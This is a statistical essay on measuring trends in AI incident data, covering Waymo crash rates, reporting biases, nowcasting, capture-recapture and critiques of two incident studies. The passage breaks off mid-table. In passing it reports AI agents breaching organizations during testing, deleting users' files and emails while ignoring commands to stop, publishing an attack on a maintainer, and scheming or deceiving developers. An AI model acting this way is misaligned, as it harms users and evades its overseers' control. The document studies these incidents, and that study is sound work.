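Crashes are much easier to measure against use. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The number of crashes per US resident therefore almost doubled. But they estimate that automated driving grew from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They give "Mitigating" a weight of 91 percent.

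The 2025 mileage is less reliable than the crash count. Mengesha and colleagues took the miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and scaled them up using its share of the industry. They chose a share near the middle of two figures, 49 percent of miles and 68 percent of crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate miles breaks the independence rule, since it assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The 2025 total would be roughly 230 million miles with the 49 percent share and 140 million with the 68 percent share. The crash rate falls in both cases, by somewhere between 20 and 55 percent.

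Waymo can skip this step because it logs every mile. As of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
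| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row represents about 180 Waymo crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected at the human rate. The last row represents about three, compared with 58 expected. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 85 and 99 percent, which is still large. These are company figures, but they use public crash filings and a method from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

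Most of the dispute is about the human benchmark. Waymo leaves freeways out of it and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. That seems fair, because dense streets have more crashes, but the result then depends heavily on the adjustment. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

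Waymo has to report even trivial contact, while the human data come from police records, which miss many crashes. US regulators estimate that 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82, so Waymo would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. The correction matters more for minor damage, where Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another. The first figure would multiply police-reported crashes by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

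The unit of the numerator can also mislead. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes, so its rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

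An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, supports the general finding. It found that Waymo vehicles had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study used data from about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

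The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. That is plausible, because someone has to judge which of Waymo's minor bumps a human driver would have reported, and 41 percent of the crashes Waymo reports change a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

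Benchmarks also change over time. In a paper covering 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for humans. The figures are now 0.67 and 3.77, because Waymo has expanded to other cities and changed how it adjusts the benchmark. Waymo's early rate came from only about three crashes, so the 63 percent increase since then is weak evidence that its cars have become more dangerous.

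Even with good mileage data, these results apply only to the kind of driving Waymo does. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. Other companies are harder to judge because inconsistent reporting leaves no common measure, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes.

### What AI companies disclose about use

No chatbot company in these comparisons publishes usage figures as complete as Waymo's mileage. For ChatGPT, Mengesha and colleagues had to work from occasional totals of weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. OpenAI's 0.15 percent is a single estimate from October 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to two whole years. At 850 million users, 0.15 percent would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

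OpenAI also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two percentages use different units and definitions, so neither can be used to check the other. OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. A future rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent might reflect a better detector rather than more people in distress.

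User totals are even less useful for agents, since one customer may run a single agent for a minute or hundreds all night. The UK's AI Security Institute could calculate a rate of unsanctioned actions because it had counted its evaluation runs. The Loss of Control Observatory has no comparable count of the agent use behind the posts it collects, so the jump in its July 2026 count could reflect more failures per agent-hour or more hours of use.

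To calculate that rate, outsiders would need each developer's monthly agent-hours and tool calls. Developers should separate tool calls that only read information from those that change files, spend money or send messages, and also report how many actions were taken without human approval. A company can count most of these in its own logs. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, such data either don't exist or aren't public.

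## Who reports, when, and why counts move with attention

Even a perfect count of use would leave the third factor in the product, the reporting probability, unknown. That probability is itself a product, because a harm has to get past four steps before it appears in a record:

**reporting probability = noticed × recognized as AI × reported × accepted**

Each term is the share of harms that pass a step, out of those that reached it. Suppose people notice half of all harms, recognize an AI system's part in 40 percent of those, and report 20 percent of the ones they recognize. If editors accept half of the reports, the record contains 2 percent of all harms. If the public then recognizes AI involvement twice as often, the count doubles without any increase in harm.

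People can notice a harm without recognizing that AI caused it. Hugging Face detected and shut down a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Without OpenAI's records, the event could easily have been recorded as an ordinary hack. Other harms go unnoticed. For example, a job applicant whom a screening program rejects by mistake usually has no way to find out.

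### Who has a reason to report

A user who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's absurd answer risks little and may get attention. Someone who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam, or who confided in a chatbot during a crisis, has good reason to keep quiet. User posts are therefore probably skewed toward absurd answers and away from painful incidents like these.

Journalists look for what is new or dramatic. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent acute events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harms. The probability that an incident is reported can also fall as that kind of harm becomes common and loses its novelty. For example, journalists may no longer cover fake videos of a finance minister selling cryptocurrency by the time the hundredth appears.

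Researchers tend to release findings in batches, when they finish a paper or an investigation. They also create some of the events they report. Of the twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues identified in AIID for 2025, three describe safety tests in which researchers prompted the harmful replies.

Deployers and developers that publish their own incidents risk losing customers and lawsuits. But a developer sometimes gains by disclosing first, because it can present the facts before a victim or a reporter does, and may influence the rules that follow. A company's voluntary disclosures are therefore a poor guide to how its incident rate is changing.

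These incentives can make a company that reports diligently look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Suppose company A has 50 incidents a year, searches its logs carefully and publishes 40 of them. Company B has 200, barely looks, and publishes 20. The published counts make A look twice as dangerous as B, even though A had a quarter as many incidents.

There is some evidence of this from English hospitals. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have better safety cultures, as measured by staff surveys. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates. This doesn't prove that hospitals that report more are safer, but it's a good reason not to rank organizations by the number of incidents they report.

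### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting reduces the role of motive, though only for events that meet the legal definition.

| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
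| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose AI code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only an anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
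| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents of similar severity | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems | Crashes above set thresholds | 5 days for severe crashes; monthly for others | Yes, with some details removed |

Two of the five have produced few or no reports so far. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies to those systems, so it will probably produce few reports before then. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports and Article 73 reports go to different authorities,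 and nobody has to combine them.

California's law, which requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, had its first real test in 2026. An official from that office said at a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

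The law's definitions explain why. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the attack doesn't fit three of the law's four categories of incident. One of the three covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The institute doubts that the attack met all these conditions. A spike detector that relied on California's filings would therefore have missed one of the best-documented AI incidents of the year.

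Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assessed the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reveal problems below the incident threshold, but outsiders will see little of them or of the incident reports. The office's yearly report to the legislature and the governor must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

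The definition may soon widen. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If the states broaden their definitions, the number of filings will jump, but that won't be evidence that models have become more dangerous.

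### A changed threshold and a false step

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has changed which automated-vehicle crashes companies must report and how quickly. Its 2021 order at first covered crashes with any property damage, however slight. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 set a $1,000 minimum for crashes reportable only because of property damage. It also gave companies five days instead of one to report severe crashes. For driver-assistance systems, a tow alone no longer makes a crash reportable.

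Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 60 crashes a month, 24 of which cause less than $1,000 in damage and don't require a report for any other reason. After the amendment, the fleet files 36 reports a month. A changepoint method would correctly date a 40 percent drop in reports to June 2025, although the cars are crashing as often as before.

The amendment also affects Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of driverless-car crashes, which put the rate at 9.4 per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. If their 2024 reports include minor crashes, part of that fall comes from the rule change. Suppose 30 percent of crashes were below the new threshold, and 60 percent of the 2025 crashes happened after it took effect. Under the old rule, the 1,021 reports for 2025 would have been about 1,245, and the rate would have been about 6.6, still well below 9.4. About 70 percent of crashes would have to be below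 the threshold to erase the fall, which seems unlikely. The crash rate therefore probably did fall, but by less than reported.

When a reporting rule changes, the usual fix is to count only events that both versions cover. Automated-vehicle crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag were reportable before and after the June 2025 change, so the change doesn't create a step in their count.

### Where the collectors look

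Databases without a legal mandate have no fixed threshold, and their coverage depends on where their editors and software search. From February to April 2026, AIID's editor intensively searched news sources and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. Atherton's roundup of the 109 incidents added in those months lists 22 under scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media, the largest category. At least nine of the 22 come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several of those nine date from 2023 or 2024.

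Without those nine entries, the fraud category would have 13, fewer than the 16 for political misinformation. Some of the political entries came from the same region, so fraud might still have been the largest category. But an estimate of fraud's growth based on all 22 entries would largely reflect what one editor read. The searches improve the archive by correcting a bias toward English-language news. For trend analysis, the editors would need to log which searches they ran and when, so that analysts could exclude the entries a new search produced.

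The OECD's monitor has a different problem. Its software can record news about incident counts as an incident. In March 2026, news outlets covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users. The monitor's record of that coverage, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), lists 15 articles from two days, seven of them from Greek outlets. The software labeled 14 of the articles as describing an incident and one a hazard, so the monitor recorded the study as a single incident.

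When the press covered the Loss of Control Observatory's count of over 300 incidents for July, the monitor filed that coverage as an AI incident too, in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. These records can make a count too low, because hundreds of cases add only one to the total, or too high, if the monitor already holds some of those cases individually and so counts them twice. They also make two sources look as if they agree when one is only repeating the other.

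A database can also influence the press. In February 2026, Atherton wrote on AIID's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, the Guardian ran a story whose headline attributed the finding to a "study". If such a story leads reporters to look for more deepfake fraud, AIID's editors will find more of it in the news.

### Publicity that produces reports

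Drug-safety specialists call a rise in reports caused by publicity **stimulated reporting**. Publicity can make every step toward a report more likely. People watch for the harm, connect it with the product, learn where to report it, and find that journalists or editors are now interested.

One of the most extreme cases involved Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine whose manufacturer changed its inactive ingredients in 2007. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare*, report that New Zealand's monitoring center had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. The active ingredient was the same, and tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets.

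A later study, *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012), examined reports before and after television news items about the drug. Reports rose after the broadcasts, mainly for the symptoms the broadcasts mentioned. This is fairly strong evidence that publicity affected reporting, because symptoms caused by a fault in the tablets would not be expected to match the television coverage. But the broadcasts could also have helped people identify symptoms they really had.

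Most official warnings seem to have much less effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, studied 100 drugs for which the FDA had issued an alert. They compared the number of reports before and after each alert, then did the same for a sham alert on a date when nothing had happened. Reports rose by at least 1 percent after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. A few drugs showed a clear jump, but for most the alert made no visible difference.

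The two results are compatible. Many FDA alerts get little press, and most of the FDA's reports come from drug companies, which are legally required to report. The Eltroxin case was national news and involved a drug that patients took every day. Public AI incident databases seem closer to the Eltroxin case, because they depend on the press and few of those who submit reports are legally required to.

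Abraham and colleagues tested for the effect in AI data by adding Google searches for "deepfake" to their model of AIID's deepfake incidents. In the model, searches one standard deviation higher were associated with 88 percent more incidents. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 15 percent fewer incidents to four times as many. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a real rise in deepfakes would make people search for the word. Adjusting for search volume could therefore remove part of a real rise in incidents.

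In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's mandatory records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But AIID had more vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The increase was small enough to be chance, but even a flat count would not have shown that one of California's two largest robotaxi fleets had suddenly stopped operating.

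Event dates can help separate publicity from a real rise. A new fault should mostly produce reports of recent events, while publicity also brings out old ones. In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April. The two companies' cases cluster in July by announcement date, but the events themselves were spread over several months. An analyst can also check the count for the publicized harm against a comparison series, a second count that gets similar attention, as the Loss of Control Observatory does.

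### Correcting for late reports

Sorting incidents by the date they happened creates a different problem, because the latest months are always incomplete. An incident enters the data only if its report arrives before the analyst looks, which statisticians call **right truncation**. Even a steady series then seems to fall at the end, and this false decline can hide the start of a real spike.

**Nowcasting** estimates the final count from the part already in. Suppose a database has 12 incidents for last month, and in the past 40 percent of a month's incidents had normally arrived by this point. The estimate is

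12 / 0.40 = 30

so about 18 incidents are still to come. If each incident has an independent 40 percent chance of having arrived already, the final total has a 95 percent range of about 19 to 45. An alarm set at 40 should probably not go off, but a final count of 40 is quite possible.

That range assumes the 40 percent is exactly right. If the true share were 30 percent, the estimate would be 40, and at 50 percent it would be 24. Publicity can also change the share. If a news story speeds up reporting so that 60 percent of incidents are in by now, 12 reports imply only 20 incidents, and dividing by 0.4 will overestimate the total by 50 percent. Division also can't correct the count for a month with no reports, since zero divided by 0.4 is still zero.

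Reporting delays in AI incident data differ greatly by subject. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for AIID's vehicle incidents. They fitted a curve in which half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, but nearly a fifth take more than six months. Coverage of lawsuits and investigations may account for some of the long delays. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7 percent of incidents had a report within four months. They therefore corrected only the last four months of the deepfake series, multiplying the most recent month by up to five, so one extra report in that month can add five incidents to the estimate.

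The one-day figure probably overstates how complete the recent data are. A delay that short must be the time until a news story appeared, not the time until an editor added the incident to AIID. Of the 107 dated incidents in Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026, 24 were at least four months old when they entered the database, and half of those have "deepfake" in their titles. A correction based on publication dates can't account for these late additions.

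Truncation also biases the estimate of the delay. Abraham and colleagues' data end in the autumn of 2025, so they include incidents from that summer only if they were reported quickly. Slower reports are missing, which makes recent delays look shorter than they are. To avoid this bias, an analyst needs dated copies of the whole database. Comparing the count for a month such as March 2025 in each later copy shows how long that month's count takes to become complete.

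### Making people willing to report

Aviation has the best-known system for making incidents more likely to be reported. In 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach procedure. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't spread beyond United. The US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 to collect reports of such near misses.

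Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names and other identifying details before sharing anything. Someone who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or license suspension from the Federal Aviation Administration. This protection covers only unintentional violations by people with no violation in the previous five years, and it excludes crimes and accidents.

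Such rules can greatly affect a count. In 2001, Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers mandatory but confidential and free of punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004) says that the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The new rules are a much more plausible explanation for the 65-fold increase in total reports than a change in safety, but the figures can't show how much of it came from confidentiality and how much from the duty to report.

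Abraham and colleagues recommend similar protection for AI companies that disclose near misses. That would probably produce many more useful reports, but any series that spans the change couldn't be used to measure harm. ASRS warns that its numbers can't show how often events happen, because reporting is voluntary.

### Measuring what is missing

The most direct way to measure the reporting probability is a **completeness audit**, in which auditors find harms without relying on reports, then check how many had been reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 such studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* and found that a median of 94 percent of drug reactions had gone unreported.

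California's crash filings provide a rough check on AIID's coverage. Abraham and colleagues counted 793 collisions in the state's records, while AIID had 75 vehicle incidents over a longer period, some of them from other states. This means AIID captured fewer than one in ten of California's recorded collisions. Low coverage would distort a trend little if it were constant, but the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.20 after allowing for a delay of up to six months.

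For chatbots, a company could have graders and clinicians check a random sample of conversations and see how many of the harmful ones had led to a complaint. The audit would have to be large enough to find about 570 harms in each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the reporting probability from 10 to 15.5 percent, which would be enough to explain AIID's whole increase in 2025.

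When no complete source exists, **capture-recapture** estimates the missing incidents from the overlap between two incomplete ones. Biologists developed it to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two databases hold n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 90, and 30 are in both. The second database contains half of the incidents in the first, so it presumably contains half of all incidents, which makes the total 180. The two databases together hold 120, so 60 are missing from both. The 95 percent range for the total is roughly 143 to 217.

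Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AIID and the OECD's monitor don't meet that condition because both rely on the news. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen, the press covers 200, and each database independently records half of those. Each database then has 100 incidents and they share 50, so the estimated total is 200, which leaves out the 800 incidents the press didn't cover.

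The estimate also depends on matching incidents correctly. If software misses ten of the 30 shared incidents in the earlier example, the estimate rises from 180 to 270. Matching errors have a larger effect when the counts are small. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of self-harm or suicidal thoughts involving chatbots in AIID and three individual cases of suicide or self-harm in the OECD's monitor. The estimate would be nine if the two sources shared two of those cases, but 18 if they shared only one.

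A better pairing would combine a news database with a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospital records or complaints to a regulator. With a third source, an analyst can estimate how strongly the two sources in each pair depend on each other, but can't identify the kinds of incidents that all three tend to miss.

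## What the methods found in public AI incident data

Two research teams that share a member have applied these methods to public AI data in enough detail for others to check their work. Abraham and colleagues tested whether AIID's entries on driverless cars follow the crash reports that California requires, then used similar methods on deepfakes, for which no official record exists. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted posts on X in which users showed AI systems deceiving or disobeying them.

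### Driverless cars against California's crash filings

Abraham and colleagues wanted to place each kind of incident in a phase, as health agencies do with epidemics. Their six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated (a steady high level without effective controls), endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Their method has five steps:

1. Correct the latest months for late reports.
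2. Divide by exposure where a figure exists.
3. Adjust for media attention. They did this for deepfakes but not for cars, because they judged that press coverage of crashes fades quickly.
4. Search for changes of level, using PELT and a hidden Markov model.
5. Give each month a phase, based on how far its count is from the average and on the slope over three months.

For the cars, a month without incidents counts as "no evidenced occurrence", and one with a slope above 0.05 counts as rapid expansion. In practice all remaining months are endemic, and each month's incident count determines whether it is classed as mitigated.

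These rules are too sensitive for such small counts. The slope over three months is half the difference between the last count and the first, so one extra incident in the last month produces a slope of 0.5, ten times the slope threshold. A month with one incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the series' average. Abraham and colleagues state a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations, which makes such a month "unmitigated", but their published totals match a threshold of 0.5, which makes it "mitigated". Switching between the two thresholds changes the label of 26 of the 128 months.

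They applied the rules separately to AIID's incidents and to the collisions that companies reported to California. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable, because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had collisions in every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is still poor, but better than 0.062 suggests.

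Abraham and colleagues describe the comparison as covering 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Their percentages fit 85, so one of the dates is probably wrong. The error probably doesn't change the conclusion, because even if all 11 extra months were mismatches, removing them would raise the agreement only to 18 percent. They repeat the kappa of 0.062 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

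The low correlation between the two records' monthly counts, 0.123, was also partly unavoidable, because AIID's counts are so small that chance accounts for most of their variation. They have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Under a Poisson model, the variance due to chance equals the mean, which leaves 0.13, or 17 percent of the variance, for real changes in the underlying rate. Even a perfect measure of that rate would correlate with the counts at only about √0.17, or 0.42. The 95 percent interval around 0.123 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.34, so the records may have a weak link that this comparison was too small to detect.

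PELT found five changepoints in California's collisions and three in AIID's incidents. Two dates, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both. But every date falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month, as a widely used Python package does by default. With only 14 possible dates, three chosen at random would match at least two of California's five about a quarter of the time, so the two matches are weak evidence that the records agree. The true changes could also be two or three months away from the reported dates.

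Abraham and colleagues also looked for the effects of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company suspensions. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after and found no significant change. Six months of AIID data contain only about four of these incidents on average, and the count would have to rise to about 13 to pass an ordinary 5 percent test, even before correcting for testing 17 events. The lack of significant effects is therefore weak evidence about whether the events mattered.

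The fall in incidents per mile could easily be chance, because it is based on only 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles in four years. Over the full 128 months, AIID's count rose by about 44 percent every three years, which is statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues estimate that use grew about a hundredfold over the period, so recorded incidents per unit of use must have fallen by well over 90 percent. Safer cars may explain some of that fall, but journalists have probably also lost interest in minor crashes.

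### Whether experts did better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics from an incident database aren't enough and that experts must read the reports. To demonstrate this, they read AIID's car incidents. They excluded Tesla incidents because a human driver was supervising. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the number of miles driven. They then looked for reports that marked a change in how many cars were on the road.

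They found three such changes. Waymo's first recorded California incident came in February 2016, before the comparison with the state's filings begins. A Cruise collision in June 2022 marked that company's expansion, and the dragging of a pedestrian in October 2023 led to its withdrawal.

| Changepoint in California's filings | PELT on AIID's incidents | Expert reading of AIID's reports |
|---|---|---|
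| April 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| February 2021 | Same month | Missed |
| December 2021 | Missed | Six months later |
| August 2023 | Missed | Two months later |
| November 2024 | Same month | Missed |

The experts therefore found at most two of the five, the same number as PELT. The ICML abstract correctly says that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss", but the experts also missed the two that the statistics found.

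The comparison wasn't a fair test of either approach. The researchers did the reading themselves and already knew about Cruise's withdrawal. They also worked from cleaner data, since the statistical analysis included the Tesla incidents and one about the Waze navigation app's directions during a wildfire. A better test would remove the irrelevant incidents first, run PELT on the rest, and ask several experts who hadn't seen California's filings to mark the changes independently.

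There is still a good argument for reading the reports, because they can contain information that their counts don't. A reader can learn from one article about Cruise's suspension that a large fleet has left the road, which AIID's monthly counts didn't show. A PELT analysis of Cruise's own mandatory filings did find a changepoint within three months of the suspension. However, this study doesn't show how reliably experts can extract such information from the reports.

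### Deepfakes and the break in March 2022

The deepfake series covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues predicted each month's count from GitHub stars for deepfake tools, Google searches and a smooth time trend. They subtracted the prediction from the actual count on a logarithmic scale and treated the difference as the remaining risk. PELT detected the main break in March 2022. Over the 43 months from March 2022, the remaining risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake incidents have become endemic.

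The rise in recorded incidents is large enough to see without these methods. AIID recorded fewer than one deepfake incident every three months before the break and 6.5 a month afterward. The adjusted series is useful if it adds reliable information about when the rise began, what caused it and whether it has ended.

The baseline in this series is the average of the whole period, so any months above it have to be balanced by months below it. The first 40 months averaged −0.05 standard deviations, the next 20 averaged −0.83 and the last 43 averaged +0.43:

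40 × (−0.05) + 20 × (−0.83) + 43 × 0.43 ≈ 0

The +0.43 therefore means only that incident counts were higher relative to the model's predictions in the later months than in the earlier ones. It isn't a rate of harm per deepfake or per user. The period before the break was low because incidents rose less than the model predicted, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month, not because they became rarer.

The date of the break depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues varied the half-life used to discount old GitHub stars, the main break came in February 2022 at six and 12 months and in September 2021 at 24 months. However, their main analysis put the break in March 2022 with the same 24-month half-life and the same PELT penalty. A lower penalty divides the series into five segments, and the average risk then first rises above zero in January 2023, which fits the surge in raw counts better. These breaks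 also fall on a five-month grid, so "March 2022" is more precise than the method allows.

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But their appendix describes Roop as the tool that "triggered the 2023 viral explosion". A program that took off in 2023 is a poor explanation for a break at least nine months earlier. This is also a problem for their wider argument, because the explanation was supposed to come from expert knowledge not contained in the statistics.

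The claim that risk stayed high for 43 consecutive months has a similar weakness, because it describes the average of a block of months. When Abraham and colleagues sorted the months by risk and trend, 13 of the 43 fell into low-risk groups. In the five-segment version, risk returned almost to its average in February 2025, even though incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest level in the series. The exposure index had grown so much that the model predicted about that many incidents. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that risk has fallen or that the GitHub index has grown faster than actual use.

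As a result, the same months of 2025 have three different labels: "endemic unmitigated" in the main analysis, "endemic mitigated" under the six-phase rules applied to three segments, and "rare mitigated" under the same rules applied to five segments. Abraham and colleagues chose the first because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That may be a sensible judgment, but a policymaker couldn't learn from the label whether existing controls were working.

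One result is very weak evidence that TikTok's August 2020 rule update reduced harm from deepfakes. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after the update, with a p-value of 0.002 after correction for the number of events tested. But the test compared the three months before the update with the three months after it, and at the rate of that period, those six months would contain only one or two incidents. The risk formula also uses the logarithm of the monthly count, which is undefined when the count is zero, so the result depends partly on how the software handled empty months.

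### Counting misbehavior on X

When an AI agent deletes a developer's files, the news rarely covers it, but the developer may post a screenshot. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from AISI, collects such posts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its method and first results. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the system's users or developers. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, which can involve concealment or disobedience alone. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can therefore qualify. Their method has four stages:

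1. Search X for posts that mention AI together with a word for misbehavior or alarm, and that include an image or a link to a conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.
2. Use an inexpensive language model to remove posts that are clearly unrelated. This left 183,420.
3. Have a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, score each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A total of 895 posts scored at least 5 and described real use instead of an experiment.
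4. Merge posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The highest-scoring incident received an 8. A volunteer maintainer had rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5. Under the rubric, a 5 means scheming-related behavior is more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or there are doubts about credibility.

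Merging made a large difference, because 112 posts described a single case in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues split one group of five posts into five incidents, although their descriptions show that two were about the same deleted database and two about the same erased codebase. The database case also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025. The Observatory's dates are dates of posting, so some old events may count as new ones.

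Incidents rose much faster than posts about AI misbehavior in general.

| | October 12 to November 12 | February 9 to March 12 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
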